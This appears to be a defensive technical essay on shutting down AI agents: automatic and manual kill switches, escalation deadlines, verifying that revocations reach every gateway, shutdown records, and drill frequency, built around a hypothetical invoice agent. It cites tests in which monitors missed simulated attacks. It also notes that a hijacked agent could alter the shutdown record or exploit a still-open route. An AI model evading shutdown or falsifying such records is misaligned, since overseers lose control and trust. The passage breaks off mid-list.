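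An administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's switch, whereas Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold, as TechRadar reports. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a narrower rule that disables an agent if it activates on the same records more than a set number of times. This rule is a good candidate for automation because the software only has to count, and staff can see afterwards exactly why it acted. A security score combines several judgements, so it is harder to tell whether a low one is a mistake.

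Automatic monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Half of the attacks got past it every time, and it caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how many real ones would get through, but they are still a good reason to keep a manual switch.

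False alarms are a problem even for an accurate monitor, because harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose that 10 of a company's 10,000 agent sessions are harmful, and that a monitor catches 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 8 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so the probability that a flagged session is harmful is 8 ÷ 108, or about 0.07. With the earlier costs, that is high enough to justify throttling but far too low for isolation. If a second monitor with the same accuracy and unrelated errors also flagged the session, the probability would rise above 0.85. In practice, two monitors often make the same mistakes, so the increase would be smaller.

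Many of these mistakes come from judging actions by how they look. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on tasks that looked risky but were authorised, and on tasks that looked routine but required something unauthorised. An agent using GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of the routine-looking unauthorised tasks, but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorised ones. The agents made these decisions themselves, but a monitor that relies on appearances could make the same error, for example by mistaking a large, legitimate month-end payment run for a runaway invoice agent.

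For most agents, it makes sense to automate measures that are reversible and cause little disruption, and to leave isolation to a person unless the evidence of hijacking is clear or the next action could be irreversible. A quick restore, such as MuleSoft offers, reduces the disruption from a false alarm, but a false alarm that interrupts a payment halfway through still does more harm than a few seconds of downtime.

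### Escalating at a deadline

If a person has to order isolation, the response also needs a rule for when nobody does. For its most severe monitoring alerts, OpenAI says the activity concerned should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, according to Gulf News. This default is useful because the activity pauses even if nobody responds. An invoice agent at full speed could make 600 calls in 30 minutes, so the company running it should throttle it first and set a shorter deadline.

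| Time after the alert | What the controller does | What prevents the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Limits the agent to two calls a minute, with an empty bucket, holds large payments for approval, and pages the owner | Someone shows that the alert is false |
| 5 minutes | Blocks the payment tool, leaves lookups available, and pages a deputy | Someone shows that the alert is false |
| 15 minutes | Isolates the container | Nothing, until someone approves a restart |

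If nobody answers the page, the agent can make at most ten calls before it loses the payment tool, compared with 100 at full speed. The controller has to run the timer, since a tired person may let a deadline pass. Acknowledging the page shouldn't reset the timer. Anyone who wants more time should have to give a name, a reason and a new deadline.

The controller should skip the earlier stages for some events. It should isolate the invoice agent at once if the agent tries to change a supplier's bank details or use a key that nobody issued to it. The controller should also move to the next stage early if one of its own commands fails.

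The company has to settle these rules before an incident. MuleSoft advises customers to decide and document what a soft stop and a hard stop mean for each critical agent. The company may also want different deadlines on different days, since isolating the invoice agent on a quiet Sunday is much less disruptive than isolating it when hundreds of suppliers are due to be paid. More disruptive stops could also require more authority. A clerk on the night shift could have permission to throttle the agent or isolate its container, but only someone also responsible for the two healthy agents could cut off the whole host.

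## How can an operator tell whether the shutdown took effect?

Suppose nobody answers the page, and at 10.15 the controller isolates the invoice agent's container. The dashboard changes to "isolated" because the container engine accepted the command. But the controller may have named the wrong container, or the engine may have disconnected one of the container's networks and missed another. To find out whether the agent has stopped, the operator has to check other systems, such as the gateway that receives the agent's calls and the account that payments come from.

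A harness can also report an outcome that never happened. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tested a self-built harness against a 30-item checklist. When the connection to the model closed partway through a reply, the harness stored the fragment and displayed it as a complete reply. The harness also failed the item on stopping a run, although it passed the core test that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop.

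### From the issuer's record to prevented effects

Liu and colleagues number the six stages of a revocation from C0 to C5. Something can still go wrong after each one.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0: committed | The identity service has recorded the revocation | No other system knows about it |
| C1: queued | The sender has saved a signed message about it | The message may never leave |
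| C2: acknowledged | The receiving system has returned a success code | It may lose the message |
| C3: stored | The receiving system has checked the message and saved it | The message may not reach the gateways |
| C4: enforced | Every gateway concerned has saved the refusal and issued a receipt | A payment that has already passed a gateway may still complete |
| C5: effect prevented | No forbidden effect has occurred through any of these gateways during a stated period | The agent may act by a route nobody listed, or after the period ends |

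Write e for the permission that the operator revokes, G(e) for the set of gateways that might accept it, and W for the period of observation. The rule for completion is then

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g in G(e), both C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W).

Receipts from seven gateways out of eight are therefore not enough. The formula leaves out C1 to C3, which only track the message.

Each receipt has to identify the gateway, the permission, the revocation and the time the gateway applied it, so that a receipt from last month can't stand in for today's. The evidence for C5 must come from somewhere other than the gateway's own replies, because a faulty gateway could return "denied" and still forward the payment.

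Liu and colleagues built a monitor that applies this rule. An operator first registers the gateways, the calls to watch and the period. The monitor rejects any later change to these, so nobody can drop an inconvenient gateway from the list. It returns one of four results: complete within the stated bounds, partly enforced, indeterminate or violated. If the monitor observes a call that was let through or a forbidden effect, the result stays "violated", even if the missing receipt arrives later.

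### Why delivery records cannot settle the question

Liu and colleagues prove that when a message may get lost between the receiving system and a gateway, an operator can't avoid the extra work by reading the delivery records more carefully.

The proof compares two possible histories. In both, the identity service records the revocation, the sender queues the message, and the receiving system acknowledges and stores it. In one, every gateway then installs the refusal and denies every call. In the other, the message never reaches one gateway, which keeps its old permission and lets a payment through.

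An observer who sees only C0 to C3 has identical records for both histories, so the observer has to give the same answer for both. "Complete" is wrong for the history with the payment, and "not complete" is wrong for the one in which everything worked. A cleverer program can't do better with the same records.

An operator can check whether a shutdown took effect by collecting evidence from the gateways and the places where effects occur, or can rely on a stronger guarantee about how the system behaves. For example, a gateway might refuse every call when it can't refresh its list of revocations. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that carries out agents' actions only with a valid certificate. In 1,000 test cases that cut it off from the revocation service, the broker refused requests once its cached information expired. With such a gateway, a lost message does little lasting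 harm, but an outage of the revocation service also stops healthy agents.

### What the main experiment controlled for

Liu and colleagues produced these two histories on real machines in a sixteen-host experiment, where 112 of 225 calls took effect after the revocation. The experiment's design makes it hard to attribute the late calls to anything except the cut link between one receiver and its gateways.

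Each of the 30 rounds had three phases. With normal delivery, the gateways denied all 225 calls. With the link cut, 112 calls went through. The experimenters then restored the link, waited for the four missing receipts and repeated the calls, and the gateways denied all of them again. A permanently broken gateway would have failed in this phase too. Half the rounds ran the normal phase before the fault and half ran it afterwards, so the order of the phases can't explain the result.

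During the fault, the identity service could still reach the receiver, and the calls could still reach the gateways. The experimenters counted effects by inspecting the files and database rows directly, ignoring the gateways' replies. Over 30 blocks, the fault let through 3,360 calls, which created 1,680 files and 1,680 rows.

The second deployment gave identical totals. This is reassuring about the set-up but adds less evidence than it seems, because the experimenters had decided in advance which calls went to which gateway. A smaller test on one machine, with different policy software, produced the same count.

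Another test showed a practical difficulty with repairing the fault. Once a receiver acknowledges a message, the sender marks it as delivered and no longer pending on any channel, so a backup channel has nothing to send. Liu and colleagues conclude that missing gateway receipts should trigger a repair, or that the sender should keep the message pending until the gateways enforce it.

### The run with a live agent

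Replayed calls are predictable, but an agent may try something else when a call is refused. Liu and colleagues therefore gave an unmodified benchmark agent ten tasks involving files and databases, and ran each task twice under each condition. They ended the agent's session at the identity service after its first tool call finished but before it saw the result, then let it continue.

| Condition | Runs with later calls | Later calls | Calls allowed | Effects |
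|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation reached the gateways | 17 of 20 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Revocation reached only the receivers | 18 of 20 | 344 | 344 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls when the gateways refused them, probably because it gave up or finished early. The two totals therefore don't give a failure rate. Many of the allowed calls changed nothing, and two of the runs with allowed calls had no effects. The agent used a single model and passed the benchmark's checks in only 4 of 60 runs, so the experiment shows more about how revocation affects an agent that is trying things than about how it affects one that is working well.

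The most useful runs for an operator may be the three in which the revocation reached the gateways but the agent made no later calls. The monitor gave no verdict on these runs because there was no call to test whether the gateways would refuse it. There would likewise be no basis for a verdict if an invoice agent happened to stop making calls at 10.15.

### How weaker rules fail

Liu and colleagues also compared their rule with two simpler ones on eight test cases. The revocation was actually complete in only one of the eight cases.

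| Rule for calling a revocation complete | Right about the complete case | False "complete" among the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver has stored the message (C3) | Yes | 7 |
| Every gateway has issued a receipt (C4) | Yes | 5 |
| The full rule | Yes | 0 |

The C3 rule classified every case as complete. The C4 rule flagged two cases with missing receipts but missed five others. In three of those five, an effect or an allowed call had violated the revocation. In the fourth, the observation period was still open, and in the fifth, some evidence about effects was missing.

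Liu and colleagues wrote these cases to test their monitor and ran the comparison afterwards, so the full rule was almost certain to score perfectly. The C4 rule's five errors are more informative because they show that a payment can still go out even when the set of gateway receipts is complete.

### What a completed revocation does not cover

"Complete" applies only within the bounds the operator registered. If the invoice agent has a second payment route that nobody registered, the monitor can return "complete" while the agent is still using that route. The result is also reliable only if the records the monitor receives about C0 to C2 are accurate and nobody has tampered with its stored evidence.

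Getting a revocation to every gateway can take many messages. Liu and colleagues simulated ten ways of distributing revocations to 1,000 gateways, with a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway set in advance. When 20% of direct deliveries failed, a method that sends each message directly and repairs the gaps separately let through 0.9 forbidden calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for a method in which gateways regularly check a shared log. When 50% failed, the repair method still let through only 1.7 calls per gateway, but it exceeded the limit by needing 9.5 messages per gateway. The log method stayed within the limit at 6.0.

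An operator of a payment gateway would probably accept the extra messages, since the experimenters chose the limit themselves. They were right to report the failure, because otherwise the repair method would seem to work in every case.

### Work that has already passed the check

Even after every gateway has enforced the revocation, a request that passed the check earlier may still be in transit. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tested this on widely used systems by holding a request just after a system authorised it, revoking the authority, then releasing the request.

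In Kubernetes, the test held a request to create an object, then deleted the permission that allowed it. A similar new request was correctly refused, but the held request still succeeded in all 30 trials. An operator who took the refusal as proof that the shutdown had worked would have been wrong in every trial.

NATS, a system that passes messages between programs, produced a similar result. After a purge emptied the queue, its counters showed no messages stored, pending or awaiting acknowledgement. But a program had already picked up one message, and that program published its result in all 30 trials. The counters were correct, because they covered only what NATS still held.

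The third system was Kafka, which stores streams of messages on several servers. The standard command to delete a permission can return before every server has applied the change, and in all 10 trials a server that had fallen behind still accepted a forbidden message. Even after every server had applied the deletion, a request that had already passed the check could still write its message. Santos-Grueiro therefore added a gate that blocks new use of the old permission and waits for earlier requests to finish before it reports success. With the gate, no forbidden message got through in 10 trials, and all the authorised work finished. The full version reduced throughput by 15% to 19% in the test deployment.

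Santos-Grueiro deliberately held the requests and chose the systems for their variety, so these results don't show how often such delays matter. In ordinary use the gap may last milliseconds. It lasts much longer if a worker on the second host has taken the invoice agent's Friday payment from the queue and is waiting until Friday to send it. The queue would then be empty, but the payment would still go out.

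The operator should check when each action reached the point after which nobody could prevent its effect. Khan calls this the commit point and gives the example of the request that captures a payment. The company's bank statement may show the payment two days later, so the operator should look up when the payment provider accepted it. Otherwise a payment from before the stop could look like a failed shutdown, or a payment from after it could go unnoticed until the following week.

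### Three verdicts

Zhu and Wang address a more ambitious question than whether any effects occurred during a period. They ask whether the authority that the operator withdrew can still cause an effect at any time in the future. Their verifier gives one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every listed service has blocked the old authority, and every piece of work that depended on it has been accounted for.
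- **Not quiescent:** there is sound evidence of something that can still act or has acted when it shouldn't have, such as an open job or a payment accepted after the block.
- **Indeterminate:** there is no such evidence, but something needed for a positive verdict is missing, out of date or contradictory.

The verifier considers "not quiescent" before "indeterminate", and this order affects the verdict. If the payment provider shows an open payment and the second host doesn't respond, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the open payment is enough for that verdict whatever the second host would have reported. Without the open payment, the verdict would be "indeterminate".

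The verifier can sign a quiescence certificate only if the verdict is quiescent. The certificate certifies only that the withdrawn authority can no longer produce new effects at the listed services. It doesn't show that the agent is idle, that its task is finished or that anyone has reversed its payments.

Each service installs its own fence against the old authority, so a payment may still go through if it arrives after the company withdraws the authority but before the provider installs its fence. The provider then has to issue a receipt showing that the payment came before the fence. Zhu and Wang compare the two events in the provider's log, so the company's clock doesn't have to agree with the provider's. The certificate can be valid even if that payment was a duplicate and the company still has to get the money back.

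### Messages in transit

Checking each host separately can miss a job that is moving between them. Suppose the first host reports that it has nothing left to send, then sends a payment job. The second host reports that it has received nothing, just before the job arrives. Both reports are true when made, but neither shows the payment job in transit.

In Zhu and Wang's design, every handoff has a unique identifier. When the operator withdraws the authority, the system freezes a list of the handoffs already sent under it. Each handoff must then end in exactly one of three ways: a listed service accepted it as a named piece of work, a fence rejected it, or it expired under a deadline that the system enforces. Any accepted work must also be accounted for before the shutdown can be confirmed.

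The identifiers matter because matching totals can hide a missing job. If the first host sends jobs A and B, and the second host records job A twice, both totals are two. The operator can tell that job B is missing only by comparing the identifiers.

### How well the three-verdict method has been tested

Zhu and Wang's runs with a worker process were among 17 cases, which also covered a missing fence and a message in transit. All 17 had the expected outcome. The two cases with missing evidence stayed indeterminate, and no case with known live work received a certificate. A separately written checker gave the same results for all 17.

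They also altered the recorded evidence in 44 ways, for example by moving a message so that it came after the withdrawal of authority. They then recalculated the checksums so that the checker couldn't detect the change from a mismatch alone. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions.

These tests show that the software follows its own rules. Zhu and Wang chose the cases, and no outside service took part. Their proof that the method never gives a false certificate depends on nine assumptions, and their proof that it eventually gives a certificate needs two more. They assume, for example, that the list of services is complete, that every effect passes through a service with a working fence, and that the records are authentic and survive a crash.

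Completeness is likely to be the hardest assumption to meet. If the company leaves the second host off the list, the certificate can be properly signed and still be wrong. Santos-Grueiro's first analysis of Kafka had a similar gap. It ended when the servers had applied the deletion, so it left out requests already on their way to storage.

Liu and colleagues' rule needs only receipts and observations, but it doesn't rule out an effect after the observation period. A quiescence certificate rules out later effects if its assumptions hold, but every service has to supply a fence and detailed records. For the invoice agent, the company could probably meet the certificate's requirements on its own hosts, but it may have to settle for observation at the payment provider.

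### Why a timeout means "indeterminate"

Suppose the controller tells the payment provider to cancel the agent's pending payments and gets no reply in 30 seconds. The provider may have cancelled them and sent a reply that got lost. It may never have received the request. It may also be working slowly and about to complete one of the payments. The controller gets no reply in all three cases, just as the two histories in Liu and colleagues' proof produce the same delivery records.

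Waiting longer or sending more unanswered requests doesn't tell the operator which one happened, so Zhu and Wang don't allow a timeout or any number of retries to change a verdict from indeterminate to quiescent.

A timeout doesn't show whether the shutdown worked. The controller should respond as if it failed, by isolating more of the system or calling the provider, because wrongly assuming that a payment has been stopped is worse than making an unnecessary call. But staff should record the verdict as "indeterminate" until someone has evidence. If they write "stopped", nobody will look for a payment, and if they write "failed", a clerk may assume that one went out and tell the supplier so.

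Elapsed time counts as evidence when the service enforces a deadline. If the gateway rejects expired tokens and its clock is right, the invoice agent's 60-minute token is useless after an hour, even if the revocation never arrived. This shows only that the agent can no longer use that token, and Friday's payment may still go through without it.

### Checks for the invoice agent

The most convincing evidence that a shutdown worked comes from a component that played no part in it. Lu proposes an independent verifier that checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Neither the agent nor the software that shut it down can change the verifier's criteria or records. The checks run after the shutdown because, according to Lu, they should never delay an urgent stop.

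| Check | What would show that the stop failed | What carried out this part of the stop | Is the check independent of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the container engine for the container's state | The container is running or connected | The container engine | No |
| Read the traffic log of a network device outside the host | Traffic from the container after the cut | The container engine | Yes |
| Send a test call with the agent's token | The gateway accepts the call | The gateway | Partly, because another machine makes the call but the gateway supplies the answer |
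| Ask the scheduler about Friday's payment | The job is ready to run | The scheduler on the second host | No |
| List the jobs that workers on the second host have already picked up | A worker has the payment | The scheduler | Partly, because both run on the same host |
| Read the model provider's usage log | Requests with the agent's key after the cut | The container engine | Yes |
| Read the payment provider's list of completed and pending payments | A payment from the agent that it accepted after the stop, or one still pending | The gateway and the scheduler | Yes |

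The checks that aren't independent are still worth making, because they are quick and can reveal a failure. If the container engine shows that the container is still connected, the operator can act without further evidence, but a result showing that it is disconnected is much weaker evidence that the shutdown worked.

The operator should send the test call from a separate machine, because a call from the isolated container would fail on the network whether or not the gateway blocked it. The call should request a payment, in case the gateway blocks payments but allows lookups, and the payee should be a dummy account in case the call succeeds. If the gateway runs on several machines, the operator has to test each one.

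A refusal could also mean that the gateway is down. The operator can rule this out by having a healthy agent make a call at the same time. *Optional Traps* (2026) used this method in a cloud test of a system that revokes a client's access when the client uses a decoy login. After the revocation, the gateway refused the attacker's otherwise valid token, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The first observed refusal came within 303 milliseconds of the start of the decoy login, though the test measured this only once. For the invoice agent, the same comparison would also show whether the stop had cut off neighbouring agents by mistake.

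An empty traffic log doesn't prove that the engine disconnected the container, because a paused container sends nothing even if it's still connected. Staff can test the disconnection by running a small program in the same network space as the container and checking that the program can't reach the gateway or the model provider.

The payment provider's list is the best single check because it doesn't depend on the agent-to-system map. If an unregistered third copy of the agent is running, the controller and any verifier that uses the same map will miss it, but its payments will still appear in the provider's list. Staff need a way to recognise those payments, such as a run name attached to each one, because colleagues and other agents may be paying suppliers from the same account.

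The operator also has to choose how long to watch. In tests of the *Sovereign Execution Broker*, which checked for revocations every five seconds and cached the result for up to five seconds, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start refusing every request. A gateway with a five-minute cache could accept the invoice agent's calls until 10.20 even if it is working correctly. Staff should record any payments made in those five minutes as the result of a known delay and recover them, then start the main observation period at 10.20.

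The period should last until the latest time outstanding work could act. For the access token that is 60 minutes at most, but for Friday's payment it is Friday. The company can shorten the wait if the payment provider confirms it has cancelled the payment and the second host shows that no worker still has the job.

Suppose that by 10.30 the container is paused, the gateway has refused the test call and accepted a healthy agent's call, and the scheduler shows Friday's job on hold, but the payment provider hasn't answered. The verdict is "indeterminate", even though every check on the company's own machines has passed. At 10.40 the provider sends its list, which includes a payment under the agent's run name at 10.26. The verdict changes to "not quiescent", and the operator knows to look for a way to reach the provider without going through the gateway, such as a key that nobody revoked.

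## Why record a shutdown that failed?

The company found the 10.26 payment because the shutdown was still recorded as "indeterminate" at 10.30, so someone was waiting for the payment provider's list. If the dashboard had shown "stopped", staff might have moved on to recovering the earlier duplicates and left the agent with a working route to the provider. A silent failure, in which a shutdown fails and nobody knows, is worse than a recorded failure because staff who believe the agent has stopped have no reason to try another way to stop it.

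### What an unnoticed failure costs

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 5% of attempts to stop an agent fail, and that a second method works 90% of the time when staff try it. Write q for the probability that the first attempt fails, d for the probability that someone notices, and s for the probability that the second method then works. The agent keeps running with probability

q × (1 − d × s).

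If nobody notices failures, d is zero and the agent keeps running in 5% of cases, even if the company has an excellent second method, because nobody uses it. If staff notice 90% of failures, the agent keeps running in 0.05 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.0095, or 0.95%, of cases.

| Share of failures that staff notice | Cases in which the agent keeps running |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 50% | 2.75% |
| 90% | 0.95% |
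| All | 0.5% |

To reach 0.95% without noticing any failures, the company would have to cut the first method's failure rate by about four-fifths, which is probably harder than checking and recording whether the shutdown worked.

The formula leaves out time. A failure that staff notice after an hour does far more harm than one they notice within a minute, so the company needs to find out quickly. The formula also assumes that the second method works equally well whatever broke the first. If the agent-to-system map lists the wrong host, both methods may target that host.

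### What belongs in the record

The shutdown record shows who ordered the stop, what the controller attempted on each target, and what anyone observed afterwards. The controller should write the order into the record before it sends any commands. If it then crashes halfway through, staff will find an order with no results and know that the stop may be incomplete. If the controller wrote to the record only after finishing, a crash would leave no record of the attempt. If the record's storage is down, the controller should save the order somewhere else and carry on, so that recordkeeping doesn't delay the stop.

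Each target then gets its own line with one of four results.

| Result | When it applies | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Evidence shows that the command took effect on this target | Someone watches the target until the observation period ends |
| Failed | The target returned an error, or evidence shows that it still works | The controller tries again, then tries another method |
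| Unknown | No reply came, or the evidence conflicts | The controller acts as if the command failed, and someone looks for evidence |
| No target found | The container, token or job is not where the map lists it | Someone searches for it elsewhere |

Every line also needs the error message, the time, the evidence and the name of the person who will follow it up.

Security software for office computers and servers already keeps part of such a record. When an analyst isolates a machine with Microsoft's software, the record includes the analyst's identity and comment, the machine, the time of the order and the time of the last update. It also shows whether the order is pending, in progress, succeeded, failed, timed out or cancelled, and Microsoft is right to list "timed out" separately from "failed".

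In Microsoft's published sample record, the last update has the status "succeeded" and came 66 seconds after the order. The invoice agent could make 22 calls in that time, so staff need both times to work out which payments came before the stop. However, Microsoft defines the status as that of the command, and it lists no field for evidence that the machine's traffic stopped. An operator could keep that evidence in a separate record and link the two using Microsoft's field for a customer's own identifier. Vendors' logs for agents can contain even less. MuleSoft documents a log of who quarantined which agent and when, but doesn't mention a result for each gateway.

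The result of a shutdown may change as evidence arrives. The monitor that Liu and colleagues built accepts the same receipt twice without changing anything, which makes retries safe, but it rejects a receipt that contradicts an earlier one. A shutdown controller could similarly add a new line when a result changes and never edit the old one. If isolation fails at 10.00 and works at 10.19, the record should show both, because the agent had 19 more minutes to act.

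### The invoice agent's record

Suppose the head of accounts payable orders a full stop at ten o'clock. The container engine on the first host has hung, so the controller falls back on cutting the whole host off from the network. The owner of the two healthy agents has approved this step in advance. The controller sends the command to a network switch, which rejects the controller's password because someone changed it last month.

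| Target | Result | Time | Error or evidence | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access token, at the payment gateway | Succeeded | 10.00.04 | The gateway refused a test payment and accepted a healthy agent's call | Identity administrator |
| Helper that checks bank details | No target found | 10.00.05 | Its host replied "no such process" | The agent's developer |
| Friday's payment, on the second host | Succeeded | 10.00.06 | The scheduler shows the job on hold, and no worker has picked it up | Payments engineer |
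| Container on the first host | Unknown | 10.00.12 | The container engine did not reply within ten seconds | Infrastructure engineer |
| First host's network connection | Failed | 10.00.15 | The switch rejected the controller's password | Infrastructure engineer |
| **Whole shutdown** | **Failed** | 10.00.15 | The host is still connected, and nobody has found the helper | Head of accounts payable |

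The revocation should stand even though the isolation failed. Software often undoes every step of a change if one fails, as a database does when it cannot complete a transfer between two accounts. A kill switch that did this would give the invoice agent its token back while its host was still connected. Each successful step limits the damage by itself, so the controller should keep it and continue with the others. If the revocation has also disabled a healthy agent that shares the account, the company should give that agent a new credential instead of restoring the old one.

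The overall status must not be "stopped" either, because the harness is still running and connected even though the gateway refuses the agent's payments. Someone who comes on shift in the afternoon may look only at the overall status, so the controller should calculate it from the lines above, and nobody should be able to type it in. The status is "stopped" only if every line succeeded, "failed" if any target failed or is missing, and "indeterminate" if the only problem is an unknown result.

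The controller should page the person responsible for each line that did not succeed. It should also alert the head of accounts payable, who gave the order and may assume it worked, and the owner of the two healthy agents, which may be about to lose their host. The alert should include the target that failed, what the agent can still do, and which method comes next, because "Shutdown error" alone gives an engineer nothing to act on. It must be sent by a route that does not depend on the first host.

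The agent must not be able to write to the record. Otherwise the agent, or an attacker controlling it, could change "failed" to "succeeded", and the failure would again go unnoticed. Lu requires this protection against both the agents under test and the agents that help with testing, since the helpers may behave unsafely too. A company that uses one agent to monitor another should likewise prevent both from writing to the record.

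There is also a good case for stopping the agent from reading the record. Lu's monitoring design sends findings through a one-way channel and never stores them where the agent can access them, so that the agent does not change its behaviour in response. The invoice agent's record would be even more useful to a hijacked agent than ordinary monitoring data, because it shows exactly which connection is still open.

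### What server clusters do when a stop fails

Engineers who run server clusters have worked on this problem for years. A cluster is a group of servers, or nodes, that can take over each other's work. If a node stops responding, another could start the same database, but the first may still be running and writing to the same disk. According to a manual that Red Hat hosts for Pacemaker, a widely used cluster program, the other nodes can't tell whether a node has lost power or only its network connection.

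The cluster therefore fences the node before it moves the work. Fencing here means cutting off a whole machine, usually by switching off its power through a separate device. Zhu and Wang use the term differently, for a fence that rejects requests made under an old authority. According to Red Hat's configuration guide, no other cluster operation may run during fencing. Normal operation resumes only when fencing has finished or the node has rebooted and rejoined the cluster.

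This caution can delay other work. SUSE's *Fencing and STONITH* describes a case in which the cluster would keep trying to fence a node indefinitely while all other resource operations waited. A narrower version of the rule would be enough for the invoice agent. The company should not start a replacement invoice agent until it knows the old one is off, or both may pay the same suppliers. But the company's other agents can keep working, and a clerk can pay urgent invoices by hand.

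Clusters also have well-developed rules for retrying a failed fencing action. By default, Red Hat's software allows 60 seconds for each action, and after ten failures it no longer retries immediately. An administrator can arrange the fencing devices in levels, so that the cluster tries the next level when one fails and the operation fails only if every level does. A kill switch could likewise try the container engine, then the network switch, then the host's power supply.

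In Pacemaker, all attempts with one device share a single time limit, so if the first attempt uses up the whole 60 seconds, no second attempt follows. A kill switch should instead give each attempt its own limit and repeat only commands that are safe to repeat. Disconnecting a container twice does no harm, but restarting a host twice could interrupt the repairs that followed the first restart.

A fallback is useful only if it does not depend on whatever has failed. The Pacemaker manual rules out any fencing device that relies on its target, so logging in to a node and ordering it to shut down is acceptable in a test but never in production. Fencing devices must not rely on the cluster's network, and at least one must have a different power supply from the node it controls. SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* (2026) recommends two or three devices for critical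 work. By this standard, the container engine is a weak last resort for the invoice agent, because it runs on the host that may have hung.

Even these tools sometimes report success when they have failed. The Pacemaker manual reproduces a common power-control program's warning that the program "might report success before the node is powered off". Red Hat's *Why does a fencing operation complete with success* describes a case in which an administrator ran a command to fence a node called node2. The command finished without an error and printed that it had fenced node2, but only the node's cluster software had shut down, and the node itself was still running. The invoice agent's record therefore needs the result of an independent check.

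If every device fails, an administrator can check that the node is off and confirm this to the cluster by hand. Red Hat warns that confirming this while the node is still running the cluster's software or services will corrupt data and cause the cluster to fail. A kill switch needs a similar override, because sometimes a person has pulled out the cable. The shutdown record should then show who confirmed the stop and what they saw.

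### When Kubernetes stops waiting

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, each of which holds one or more containers, and it lets administrators delete a pod without confirmation that it has stopped. Some programs fail badly if two pods run under the same identity. According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, Kubernetes normally completes a deletion only when the pod is no longer running or an administrator has removed its machine from the cluster. If the machine is unreachable, the pod stays listed as "Terminating" or "Unknown".

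An administrator who does not want to wait can force the deletion. Kubernetes then frees the pod's name at once, whether or not the pod has ended, and may start a replacement under the same name while the old pod is still running. According to the documentation, an administrator who forces the deletion is promising that the old pod will never contact the others again. The command-line tool also prints a warning that it does not wait for confirmation that the pod has ended. A Red Hat bug report shows this warning for an ordinary pod on a machine that had gone down.

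During an emergency, a forced deletion of the invoice agent's pod would look like a successful shutdown, because the pod would disappear from the list. But the agent could still be paying invoices on a host that nobody could reach. After a forced deletion, the controller should therefore never count the pod's absence from the list as evidence that the agent stopped. It should record the result as "unknown" so that someone looks for the host.

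### Faults that wait for an emergency

In the invoice example, the switch's password had been wrong for a month before anyone needed the switch. Vatn's lecture summary *TPK4120* (2022) explains how safety engineers treat such faults as a separate problem under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. A dangerous failure leaves a system unable to perform its safety function, for example when a valve can no longer close. Engineers call the failure detected if an automatic check soon finds it and raises an alarm. An undetected failure stays hidden until someone tests the whole function or a real emergency exposes it.

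Undetected failures usually matter more because they last longer. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the standard's formula for a pair of components. For faults that disable both at once, the formula multiplies the rate of detected faults by the time needed to restore the system, and the rate of undetected faults by the repair time plus half the interval between full tests. If a repair takes eight hours and the tests are a year apart, a detected fault leaves the system broken for eight hours and an undetected one for nearly 4,400 hours on average.

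Vatn derives a simple approximation for a single component. Let λ be the rate at which hidden failures occur and τ the interval between full tests. If the rate is constant and each test leaves the component as good as new, the probability that it is broken at time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises in almost a straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. The average is halfway up:

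average failure probability ≈ λ × τ / 2.

Suppose the invoice agent's kill switch develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, so λ is 0.1 a year. With one drill a year, the average failure probability is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, which is the 5% in the first illustration. The last column below again assumes that staff notice 90% of failures and that the second method works 90% of the time.

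| Interval between drills | Probability that the switch is broken when needed | Probability that the agent keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 0.95% |
| Three months | 1.25% | 0.24% |
| One month | 0.42% | 0.08% |
| One week | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Moving from yearly to monthly drills would reduce the last figure more than perfect recording would. With yearly drills, noticing every failure would reduce it only to 0.5%. The company should do both, since a drill is of little use if nobody records that it failed.

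Vatn recommends the approximation when λτ is below 0.01. A yearly drill in this example gives 0.1, but the difference is small, since the exact formula gives 4.8% instead of 5%. A bigger problem is that software does not fail at a constant rate. Hidden faults tend to arrive with changes, such as a new password, a renamed container or an updated gateway. Lu requires a fresh check whenever the relevant configuration changes, which is probably more important for a kill switch than keeping to a fixed schedule.

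### What a drill has to test

Frequent tests of the easiest part are not enough. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes an emergency valve with a dangerous failure rate of 0.016 a year. With a full test every four years, the average failure probability is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which moves the valve part of the way, reveals faults that make up 0.009 of the rate and lowers the average to about 0.015. Even hourly partial tests could not lower it below 0.014, because the other faults could still go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test.

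A company that drills only revocation has the same problem. Suppose revocation accounts for 0.06 of the kill switch's 0.1 faults a year and isolation for 0.04. If staff test revocation every week and isolation once a year, the probability that at least one is broken is about 2.1%. Isolation contributes 2 percentage points of that, which more revocation drills would not reduce.

Homeland Security Newswire uses the term "stand-down drill" for a test of whether a shutdown fully worked. After the order to stop, staff check that the agent has lost access to systems and has stopped doing anything. The article recommends giving agents no access to systems until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop. Passing one drill before launch is a sensible condition, but it is weak evidence that the switch will still work after its passwords and targets have changed.

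Red Hat's procedure for testing fencing builds up in stages, and a company could adapt it for the invoice agent:

1. Staff log in to each system the controller uses, including the switch, with the controller's own account.
2. They send each isolation command by hand to a test container or a spare host.
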